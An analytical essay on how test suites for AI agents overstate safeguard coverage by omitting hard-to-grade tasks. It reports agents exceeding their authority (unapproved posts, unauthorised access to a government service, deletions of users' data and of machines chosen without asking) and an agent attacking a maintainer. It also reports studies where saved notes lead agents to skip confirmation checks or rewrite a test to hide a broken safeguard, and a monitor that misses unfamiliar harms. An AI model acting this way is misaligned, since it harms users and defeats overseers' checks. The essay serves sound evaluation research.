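In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The Information reported that the agent posted an answer on the company's discussion forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong. An employee followed it, and sensitive data became accessible to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta said that no user data was mishandled.

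In this case, a program could have detected the unapproved post and, later, the change in who could open the data. Judging the advice would normally take an engineer, though a tester could follow it on a copy of the system and inspect the resulting permissions. A test that ended when the agent posted its answer would have recorded at most an unapproved message, because the damage came later, through a person who trusted the advice.

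The hardest of the four cases to grade began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then attributed invented quotations to him in its coverage, and later admitted that an AI tool had produced them.

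A program could confirm that the agent had published an article naming Shambaugh, and a model judge could probably recognise a personal attack. Neither could measure the damage to his reputation at the end of the run, because that depended on how readers and journalists reacted. Deleting the article would not undo the damage, because people who had read it could still remember it.

It was also hard to establish who was responsible. The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to The Decoder, said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before publication. A later post on Shambaugh's website, The Shamblog, says the operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

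### Does late discovery increase the harm?

Some harm grows until someone notices it. If an error causes an immediate loss L and then a further loss of r per day for T days, the total is L + rT. Deleting a database causes a large immediate loss, but staff usually discover it quickly. An agent that writes tactless emails may cause almost no immediate loss, but if it costs a company $200 a day in lost repeat business and nobody notices for a year, the total is $73,000.

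Late discovery can also make a reversible error irreversible. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed all deletions by 48 hours. Customers can undo a mistaken deletion with a click during that time, but they may not be able to if they don't notice it until the third day.

Harms that are easy to grade also tend to be discovered early, because a check that scores a test can often run as an alarm in a live system. A company can use the same few lines of code to fail an agent in a test and to warn staff that the number of customer records has suddenly fallen, but it has no comparable alarm for an unwise concession in an email.

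Even where an alarm is possible, a company may not have installed one. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* describes how an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 and says it discovered the activity in mid-August, though the article also gives July as the discovery date. This happened during training and evaluation, not ordinary use. It shows that people can take weeks to notice even the kind of event that computer logs can record.

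Early discovery does not always limit the damage. The PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Shambaugh learned of the article about him almost at once, but he could not stop other people from reading it. Late discovery increases harm mainly when the damage accumulates or the chance to repair it expires. Such harms may be more common in hard-to-grade tasks, but nobody has compared discovery times between those tasks and easy-to-grade ones.

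### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

An incident enters a public record only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an agent and reports it:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance of noticing × chance of attribution × chance of reporting

Suppose agents cause 100 harmful deletions and 1,000 cases of harmful advice. People notice 90% of the deletions, trace 90% of those to an agent and report 20% of the traced ones, which leaves about 16 recorded incidents. They notice 10% of the cases of harmful advice, trace 20% of those to an agent and report 5% of the traced ones, which leaves one. The record would then contain about 16 times as many deletions as cases of harmful advice, although harmful advice was ten times as common.

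These percentages are invented, but there are real reasons to expect such a gap. When a database goes missing, the victim is obvious and a log shows what happened, whereas a customer who leaves may never explain why, and the company may assume it was the price. Even if the company learns the real reason, it may prefer not to publicise its own bad judgment.

Public databases also depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Meta case relies on what news reports alleged. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Journalists favour striking stories, and a deletion that takes nine seconds makes a better headline than a slow decline in customer loyalty. An agent that attacks a named person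 also makes a good headline, so the press covers some hard-to-grade harms.

Most incidents may never become public. Cawley (2026) reports that over half of UK firms said an AI agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers. The survey appears to come from Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, and "gone rogue" could mean anything from a minor error to a serious loss. But if much of the result is accurate, the published cases are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

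Because of this reporting bias, the many recorded deletions do not refute the claim. The bias does not support the claim either, because we would also see few recorded negotiation failures if such failures were rare.

### What data would settle it

Researchers would need a sample of complete agent tasks from real workplaces, chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong. One group of raters would judge whether a program could score each task's immediate result. Experts in each field, without seeing those ratings, would identify the irreversible actions, decide which were errors and estimate the harm. Researchers would follow the tasks for a year to capture lost customers, legal claims and other late effects. They could then compare the harm per hour of work in gradeable and hard-to-grade tasks.

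The sample would have to be large or carefully chosen. If one task in 1,000 contains a harmful irreversible error, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain about one such task. Researchers could oversample tasks that include irreversible actions and then adjust the results for the oversampling.

Researchers would also need to estimate how many harmful errors the experts miss. Suppose complaints uncover 40 harmful errors, a separate expert review of the same tasks uncovers 30, and 12 appear in both sets. The experts found 12 of the 40 errors known from complaints, or 30%. If their 30 errors are also 30% of all harmful errors, the total is about 100. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes the two searches are independent. Subtle errors are likely to escape both, so the estimate would tend to be too low, probably by more in hard-to-grade work.

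A company could measure discovery times more directly by planting harmless mistakes in a trial deployment, with its managers' consent. The mistakes could include missing records and poorly judged sentences in draft emails that would not leave the company. Comparing how long staff took to find each kind would test the premise about late discovery without waiting for a real accident.

Researchers could answer parts of the question sooner with existing data. Anthropic could report irreversible calls separately for each field, and researchers could rate Stein's tools for reversibility. METR could compare each task's rating for irreversible mistakes with its rating for automatic scoring, though only within a suite chosen for automatic scoring. Incident databases could record how long each harm went unnoticed, who found it and whether anyone later repaired it.

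## How does leaving tasks out change a coverage figure?

Leaving tasks out of a test suite inflates measured safeguard coverage by the omitted tasks' share of expected harm, multiplied by the difference in coverage between included and omitted tasks. The share and the difference are both uncertain for real agents, but the formula shows how large they would have to be to matter.

### Deriving the inflation

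Imagine a complete list of an agent's opportunities for irreversible harm over a year, with the expected harm of each. Some arise in kinds of task that the test suite includes, and the rest in kinds that it omits. Let w be the omitted tasks' share of the total expected harm, C_in the safeguard coverage in the included kinds of task, and C_out the coverage in the omitted kinds. True coverage is the average of C_in and C_out, weighted by harm:

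true coverage = (1 − w)C_in + wC_out

A developer who assumes that the suite's result applies to all of the agent's work reports C_in. The inflation is the difference between that figure and true coverage:

inflation = C_in − (1 − w)C_in − wC_out = w(C_in − C_out)

The inflation is zero if the omitted tasks carry no expected harm, or if safeguards work equally well on tested and omitted tasks. It is negative if safeguards work better on the omitted tasks. For example, a law firm might have a partner check every letter its agent drafts but let the agent reorganise files unsupervised. A suite that tests only the file tasks would then probably understate the firm's coverage.

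A suite's score can also differ from C_in, for instance because the grader is faulty, because the agent recognises the test, or because the suite counts every failure equally. The total error is therefore:

score − true coverage = (score − C_in) + w(C_in − C_out)

The second term is the selection bias, which better graders alone do not remove.

### An invented example

In an invented example, safeguards prevent 95% of the expected harm in included tasks and 60% in omitted ones, and the omitted tasks carry 40% of the total expected harm. True coverage is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81, so the measured figure of 0.95 is too high by 0.14.

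The error looks larger when measured by the harm that gets through. Safeguards fail to prevent 19% of the expected harm, 3.8 times the measured 5%. If the agent's opportunities carry $10 million of expected harm a year, the developer would expect losses of $500,000, but the true expected loss would be $1.9 million. The omitted tasks account for $1.6 million of that.

Improving safeguards on the tested tasks can make the inflation worse. If the developer uses the suite to raise C_in from 0.95 to 0.99 and C_out stays at 0.60, the measured share of unprevented harm falls from 5% to 1%, but the true share falls only from 19% to 16.6%.

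The result also depends heavily on whether w is a share of harm or a share of tasks. If the omitted tasks make up 5% of the agent's opportunities and the developer uses that figure as w, true coverage appears to be about 0.93 and the inflation less than 2 percentage points. But those tasks could still account for 40% of the harm if each omitted opportunity carried about 13 times as much expected harm as an included one.

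### Bounds when nobody knows C_out

A developer who has never tested the omitted tasks does not know C_out, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives the lowest and highest possible coverage:

(1 − w)C_in ≤ true coverage ≤ (1 − w)C_in + w

In the invented example, true coverage lies between 0.57 and 0.97. The width of the range is always w, the share of harm that nobody tested, because coverage of that share is unknown.

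The economist Charles Manski has worked since the late 1980s on such problems of partial identification, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he derives the same kind of bounds for a survey with missing answers, where the width of the range is the share of missing answers.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If safeguards do no better on omitted tasks than on included ones, the upper bound in the example falls from 0.97 to 0.95. If they also prevent at least 30% of the harm in omitted tasks, the lower bound rises from 0.57 to 0.69. If they work equally well on both groups, the range shrinks to the single value 0.95. A developer who applies a suite's score to all of an agent's work makes this last assumption, often without stating it. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility describes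 this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions.

Results from a second suite can narrow the range without any assumption about C_out. Suppose the second suite tests the same agent and safeguards on a different mix of tasks, omits half of the expected harm, and measures coverage of 0.70. Its bounds on true coverage are 0.35 and 0.85. The first suite's lower bound is 0.57, so together the two suites put true coverage between 0.57 and 0.85. The second suite lowers the upper bound by 12 percentage points, even though it omits more of the harm than the first.

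Even when such bounds are wide, they accurately describe what the tests have established. Narrowing them requires either assumptions or testing the omitted tasks. The usual complaint is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. The complaint is fair if a developer has to produce a single number.

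### More runs do not remove the bias

If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a harmful failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks like those is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). The runs don't measure C_out. If each run offers one opportunity of equal harm and w is 0.40, the lowest possible true coverage is 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594. Another 2,700 runs without a harmful failure would raise this minimum to 0.5994, and further runs could never raise it above 0.60.

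Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, break down the uncertainty in an agent's average score. If a suite has M tasks and the agent attempts each one N times, the variance of the average is:

variance = (τ² + s²/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and s² is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Repeating tasks shrinks only the second term. The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from the work the tester cares about. Milletarì and Kundu warn that "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". Adding gradeable tasks cannot correct it either if hard-to-grade tasks still cannot be selected.

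Survey researchers call a related problem coverage error, which occurs when the list they sample from does not match the population they want to study, as when a telephone survey misses people without telephones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users had about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of home addresses, was off by about 4 points. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, whereas the Facebook survey's intervals were so narrow that they had almost no chance of containing it.

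Larger samples make this kind of mistake more misleading, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which analyses a 2024 US presidential election poll, shows that when the bias stays fixed, the number of standard errors between the estimate and the truth grows with the square root of the sample size. In the invented example, a suite of 100 tasks would give a coverage of 0.95 with a margin of about 0.04, and the true value of 0.81 would be 6 standard errors away. With 10,000 tasks, it would be 64 away.

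Bradley and colleagues express the damage as an effective sample size, which is the size of a truly random sample that would be equally accurate. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was less than 10 people. A similar calculation for the invented example gives 0.81 × 0.19 / 0.14² ≈ 8. So even an unlimited number of gradeable tests would estimate true coverage no more accurately than eight opportunities drawn at random in proportion to their expected harm and graded perfectly. If w were 0.05, the equivalent sample would be about 200 opportunities.

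Designers of one of the large surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that theirs was useful for tasks such as deciding where to send resources. Gradeable suites can be defended in a similar way. A developer can use a suite of file tasks to learn whether a new model deletes files more often than the last one, whatever the suite omits.

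### When reweighting works

If a suite contains every kind of task but in the wrong proportions, a designer can correct the result by giving the underrepresented kinds more weight. Suppose a suite has 90 tasks about deleting files and 10 about making payments. Safeguards prevent 98% of the harm in the file tasks and 80% in the payment tasks, so the unweighted average is 96.2%. If payments carry half of the expected harm in this work, each payment task should have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each file task 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The corrected coverage is 89%.

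*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar correction for AI benchmarks, replacing equal weights with weights based on how people use a system. A coverage figure for safeguards also needs to weight tasks by potential harm.

Reweighting fails if the suite leaves out a relevant kind of task entirely. If negotiations account for 40% of the harm and the suite has none, their weight would have to be 0.4 divided by zero. Reweighting therefore requires positivity, which means that every relevant kind of case had some chance of being selected. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) gives the example of a medical trial that admits only patients under 85. The recommended remedy is to apply the results only to people under 85. A developer could similarly report coverage only "on file and payment tasks". That would be honest, but *Transportability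 without positivity* (2023) points out that restricting the population no longer answers the original question. A company whose agent also negotiates would still not know its overall coverage.

Designers can combine the two methods by reweighting the kinds of task they have tested and using bounds for the rest. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses bounds for reviewer-paper pairings with unobservable outcomes, filling in first the lowest possible score and then the highest.

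Adding a few tasks of the missing kind makes reweighting possible, but may not make it reliable. If a suite of 100 tasks includes two negotiations, and negotiations account for 40% of the harm, each of the two determines 20% of the reweighted score, so changing one verdict would move measured coverage by 20 percentage points.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit such weights. Developers can use the method to determine when they have tested an agent enough. The test tasks can differ from real use if the ratio between the two distributions is known and has an upper limit. Testers can guarantee an upper limit by drawing a fixed share of tasks at random from real use. If they draw a fifth of their tasks this way, no task needs a weight above 5. But they have to grade whatever tasks come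 up, including the ones that designers usually avoid.

The tested tasks must also resemble the untested tasks of the same kind. A designer might include negotiations that end in a single price because a program can score them. Giving those tasks more weight would not show how safeguards perform in a dispute over who is to blame for a missing delivery.

Uruguay's national statistics office faced these problems after its 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In Montevideo, it missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) uses the formula above for the resulting bias, multiplying the share of people missed by the difference between the averages for the counted and the missed. Among the people counted, 17.3% lived in homes built of inadequate materials, compared with an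 estimated 24.3% of those missed. The bias is therefore 0.103 × 7.0 ≈ 0.7 percentage points, close to the office's correction from 17.3% to 18.1%. It is small because the share missed, w, is only about 0.10 and the gap is moderate.

To make the correction, the office gave more weight to households in areas where it had missed more people, and capped the first set of weights at 2.5 to keep the results stable. This assumes that the missed households resemble their counted neighbours, which Ferreira and Goyeneche acknowledge may not be exactly true. The office had also tried filling in absent households with data copied from similar ones it had counted, but the estimates hardly changed. Adding variations on the gradeable tasks already in an agent test suite would probably change its results just as little.

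### Can anyone estimate w?

The formula needs a value for w, which is much easier to estimate as a share of tasks than as a share of harm. Uruguay used a separate follow-up survey to estimate the share of people it had missed. A company could similarly estimate the omitted share of tasks by taking a random sample of its agent's real tasks and checking which ones the test suite would have excluded. Estimating the share of harm also requires someone to judge how bad each possible outcome would be and how likely it is. Existing usage data and incident records are not enough to settle either judgment.

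Rare disasters make the estimate especially unstable because no company has enough experience to know their probability even to within a factor of ten. The invented agent has $10 million of expected harm a year, of which $4 million comes from omitted tasks. Suppose the omitted tasks also include one opportunity to cause a loss of $10 billion. If the yearly chance of that loss is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from omitted tasks rises to $5 million and w rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, w rises to 0.70.

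Li, Hays and colleagues study a related problem. They estimate the probability that an agent's next session will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. They note that no useful upper bound on this probability can be set in advance, because the unseen failures might be spread over a very large number of rare types. Their method can set one using data from real coding sessions. In experiments that resampled about 5,000 such sessions, it needed an average of 3,045 correctly labeled sessions to bound the probability below 10%. This bound limits how often new failures occur, not how much harm they do, so the unseen failures could still account for most of the expected harm.

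The objection rules out a precise estimate of true coverage, but many decisions don't need one. Suppose a developer measures C_in at 0.95 and claims that true coverage is at least some target. The claim holds as long as w is no greater than:

(C_in − target) / (C_in − C_out)

The table gives this limit for two targets and three values of C_out:

| Claim about true coverage | C_out = 0 (worst case) | C_out = 0.60 | C_out = 0.80 |
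|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.90 | w up to 5% | w up to 14% | w up to 33% |
| At least 0.80 | w up to 16% | w up to 43% | Any w |

If informed people think w lies between 0.20 and 0.40, and C_out is 0.60, the claim of 0.90 is too high for every w in that range, while the claim of 0.80 still holds. If C_out could be zero, neither claim is reliable.

A range for w can also be enough to choose between safeguards. Suppose safeguard A prevents 95% of the harm in included tasks and 60% in omitted ones, while safeguard B prevents 90% and 80%. A looks better on the test suite, but B has higher true coverage whenever w is above 0.20. People who disagree about whether w is 0.30 or 0.60 should still choose B.

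If w could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.60 and C_out is unknown, true coverage in the example could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.98, a range too wide to support more than a few claims. Testing even a small number of omitted tasks would narrow this range. If testers drew 40 of them in proportion to their expected harm and found coverage of 0.60, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. With w at 0.40, the range for true coverage would shrink from 0.57–0.97 to about 0.75–0.87, assuming the graders judge all 40 tasks correctly.

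## What is known about the size of the gap?

No published study appears to compare how much harm the same safeguard prevents on gradeable and hard-to-grade tasks, so the size of the gap is unknown. Researchers have measured related quantities, such as how often experts reject work that passed an automatic test, but these are only proxies.

A direct study could find a large gap with few tasks. Suppose a safeguard prevents harm in 95% of gradeable tasks and 60% of hard-to-grade ones. If every task carries equal harm and the verdicts are reliable, testers would need about two dozen tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 140 of each to distinguish 95% from 85%. Most of the effort would go into getting reliable verdicts on the hard-to-grade tasks.

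### Asking before a payment and before a message

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the models' safety tests, includes something close to a direct comparison for one safeguard, the confirmation request. It reports scores for how well models follow a policy on asking the user before they act on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes communication. The other six models tested, going back to GPT-5.2, scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on both.

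A program can check a payment more easily than it can judge a message, so these scores are some evidence against a large gap. But they measure only whether the agent asks. A person still has to notice the problem, and a wrong account number is easier to spot than an unwise sentence. Suppose users catch 90% of the bad payments they are shown and 30% of the bad messages. If the agent asks 99% of the time for both, about 89% of bad payments and 30% of bad messages would be caught. These catch rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require people to review both kinds of request.

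### What maintainers think of patches that pass

METR has twice compared automatic scores with fuller human review of the same work. In its August 2025 study of 18 real software tasks, METR's staff judged that even the four submissions that passed the projects' own tests were not ready for use. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do such tasks from scratch.

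Four submissions are too few to estimate a rate. Even if half of all passing submissions were usable, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. METR's staff also reviewed the submissions themselves, and the two projects have stricter standards than much other software.

The second study, from March 2026, is larger and uses better-qualified reviewers. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models wrote for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

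Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the best achievable score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 0.34/0.68 = 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

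The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch by an AI as a good patch by a person. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and accepted them more readily. If so, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic tests. This looks reasonable, since a check of 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

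Conditions in the study differed from ordinary code review. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. METR told them to overlook missing tests because it had not asked the agents to write any, and this probably helped the agents. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after comments, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

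The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It also looks very different when measured as a time horizon. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged its patches, but only about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are less stable than the 24-point average because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

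### Why 24 points is not the gap in coverage

METR's 24 points measure grading error on tasks that a benchmark already includes, because both of METR's graders judged the same tasks and every task came with automatic tests. They don't measure anything about the tasks a benchmark leaves out, so it would be a mistake to use them in the inflation formula as the difference in coverage between included and omitted tasks.

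The studies also measure usefulness rather than safety. A maintainer may reject a harmless patch because it is wordy, or accept a tidy one with a rare fault that deletes a customer's records. In both studies, reviewers saw the patches before anyone used them. In a real project, that review is a safeguard, and a rejected patch is an example of it working.

Even the direction of the difference may not carry over to safety tests. Fuller review lowered the agents' scores in METR's studies because the experts applied extra requirements. In a safety test, an expert might raise the score instead. For example, a grading program might count every deleted file as harm, while a reviewer who read the user's request might find that the user wanted some of them deleted.

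METR's results give reason to doubt that good behaviour on the measured parts of a task extends to the unmeasured parts. In the August study, poor documentation was common both in submissions that passed the tests (75%) and in those that failed (89%), and formatting faults were about equally common in both groups. If an agent's discretion in an email is as loosely related to its test scores, those scores are a poor guide to its discretion. This argument is by analogy and rests partly on only four passing submissions.

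### How a saved note can switch off a safeguard

Research on agents that remember earlier sessions provides a closer proxy for safeguard coverage. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies whether notes from harmless chores make an agent less careful later. The safeguard in its main experiment is the agent's own habit of checking before it takes an irreversible action.

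In the first of the experiment's two stages, the agent did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the simulated user replied with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and could save a note for future sessions. The reply had six versions, which gave 120 combinations of chore and reply for each model.

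In the second stage, the agent began a new session with the note loaded and faced a simulated task with much higher stakes. Liang and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios in which the agent could find a reason to ask the user before going ahead, half about coding and half about everyday life. In another 100 scenarios, the agent could discover the problem by running an optional check itself. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later scenarios at a median of 9. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without the required check.

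Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of scenarios. In one case, an agent that had noted "do not ask for confirmation" during a clean-up later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

The notes often turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the instructions behind them, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions. Careful note-taking may not solve the problem, because the rates still rose to between 10% and 60% when the agents received the full record of the earlier session instead of a note.

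Some of the failures may have happened because the agent was following the user's request not to be disturbed, but agents also skipped checks that they could have run without disturbing anyone. Sonnet 4.6 skipped such a check in 66% of runs on the coding scenarios.

### What a clean start hides

The experiment matters for gradeability because test designers often reset everything before each run, including the agent's memory. A test with that reset would record a failure rate below 1% for Sonnet 4.6 and miss the rate of about 80% that results from an ordinary request to stop asking.

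The effect on the overall failure rate depends on how often agents carry such notes in real use. Suppose 5% of high-stakes sessions begin with one, and the failure rate is 80% in those sessions and 1% in the rest. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 5%, about five times the rate that would be measured in a test with a clean start. The 5% share is invented, since nobody has published the true share.

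Both the harm and the test in these scenarios are still gradeable. Liang and colleagues could reset each run to the same starting point, with the same saved note. Designers can therefore close this gap by varying what an agent remembers at the start. They would have to decide which histories to include, but they would not need better graders.

The results are also some evidence against a large difference between kinds of work. On the confirmation scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 81% of coding runs and 79% of everyday-life runs, although all of its notes came from coding. The two rates differed by at most 9 percentage points for all five Claude models tested. However, everyday-life work is not the same as hard-to-grade work, and every scenario had a specific check that the agent should have made, so the researchers could score both groups the same way.

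In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues tested agents on feedback, which is harder to grade. Notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event raised Sonnet 4.6's preference for the user's weaker poem from 21% to 55%. Notes from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback led Opus 4.7 to invent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%. Saved notes can evidently distort both agents' judgment and their requests for confirmation. The two experiments used different notes and measured different failures, so the difference between their rates is not an estimate of the gap.

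A third experiment shows how an automatic score can hide a failure. Agents first practised a legitimate repair, updating old tests to match correct code. They then received code with a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that let an unknown user delete data, along with a correct test that detected the fault. In 82% of runs with notes from the earlier repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without notes. A grader that only checked whether all the tests passed would have counted these runs as successes. Liang and colleagues identified the failures by checking whether the final test could still detect the fault.

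None of these rates describes ordinary use. Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harmful effects, kept them short, and tested mostly Claude models. The experiments are good evidence that one kind of safeguard can fail outside the conditions of a clean test, but they are not good evidence of how often it fails.

### OpenAI's test of destructive actions

OpenAI has tested its coding agents for data destruction since at least late 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. An agent might treat such an edit as a mistake and reverse it, and the user would lose the work.

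OpenAI responded by training the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. It then built an evaluation to measure whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training and evaluation for GPT-5.2-Codex. By the time of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had also instructed the agent, through its command-line tool, to clarify conflicting edits with the user.

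In this example, the developer trained an agent to avoid a harm that a program can check, and then measured the same kind of harm. A good score is not enough to tell whether the agent has become more careful in general or has only learned to leave users' edits alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on this evaluation and on a harder one. The harder evaluation uses long tasks in which the agent has to undo its own changes without touching the user's:

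| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work in long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on the second, where it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. Both tests concern the loss of a user's changes, which a program could check for. The 80-point difference therefore shows that coverage can vary widely within gradeable work. Any study of gradeability bias would have to match its tasks for length and difficulty, or it could mistake a difference like this one for the effect of gradeability.

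GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 0.83 on the first test, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. (OpenAI had published 0.90 for GPT-5.5 in April, but warns that comparison figures can change between cards.) The drop is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed the conditions as well as the model. It had evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

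An agent can also avoid damage without completing its task. When OpenAI counted only runs in which the agent both completed the task and avoided overwriting data, Sol and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.44. In another 39% of runs, Sol avoided damage but didn't complete the task. In some of those runs, it may have seemed cautious only because it didn't get far enough to do harm.

### A sample of real work

OpenAI also runs a test that starts from real work instead of designed tasks. The company takes sessions in which its staff used coding agents and has a new model redo the last turn, with another model simulating the tools. A language-model monitor then rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

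In April, OpenAI put the rate of level-3 behaviour at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, but described the absolute rate as low.

This method has an advantage for measuring gradeability bias, since nobody picks the sessions for having an automatic score. But the rate is a share of all turns, most of which probably offer no chance to do serious harm, whereas safeguard coverage is a share of opportunities. If one turn in 1,000 offered an opportunity, a harm rate of 0.01% would mean the agent did harm in 10% of its opportunities. If one turn in 100 did, the figure would be 1%. The sessions also come only from coding work inside OpenAI.

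The monitor may miss harms that its designers did not foresee. OpenAI tested this by removing each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still gave 95% of the level-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a serious but unfamiliar harm.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions

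OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. Within a week, developers had made three separate complaints that it had destroyed their files or live data, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. One developer said the damage began after the agent had finished the task.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the likely cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI looked into "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most often happened when users gave Codex full access to their computer, without its sandbox or its automatic review of risky actions. The agent tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files. It then mistakenly deleted the original home folder.

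Sottiaux said the accidental file deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He accepted that the agent should not behave this way even with the safeguards off. OpenAI planned to change the agent's instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add further protections.

His explanation may not cover every case. Techzine reported that developers had also lost entire production databases, and deleting a home folder would not normally destroy a database on another machine. OpenAI had already seen a different kind of mistaken deletion among its own staff. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, which may have erased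 unsaved work.

These reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times people used the agent in the same way. If there were five deletions, the rate would be 1 in 20,000 over 100,000 sessions with full access and no sandbox, but 1 in 2 million over 10 million such sessions. The number of deletions is also uncertain, since some victims may not have complained publicly.

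### Do the deletions show gradeability bias?

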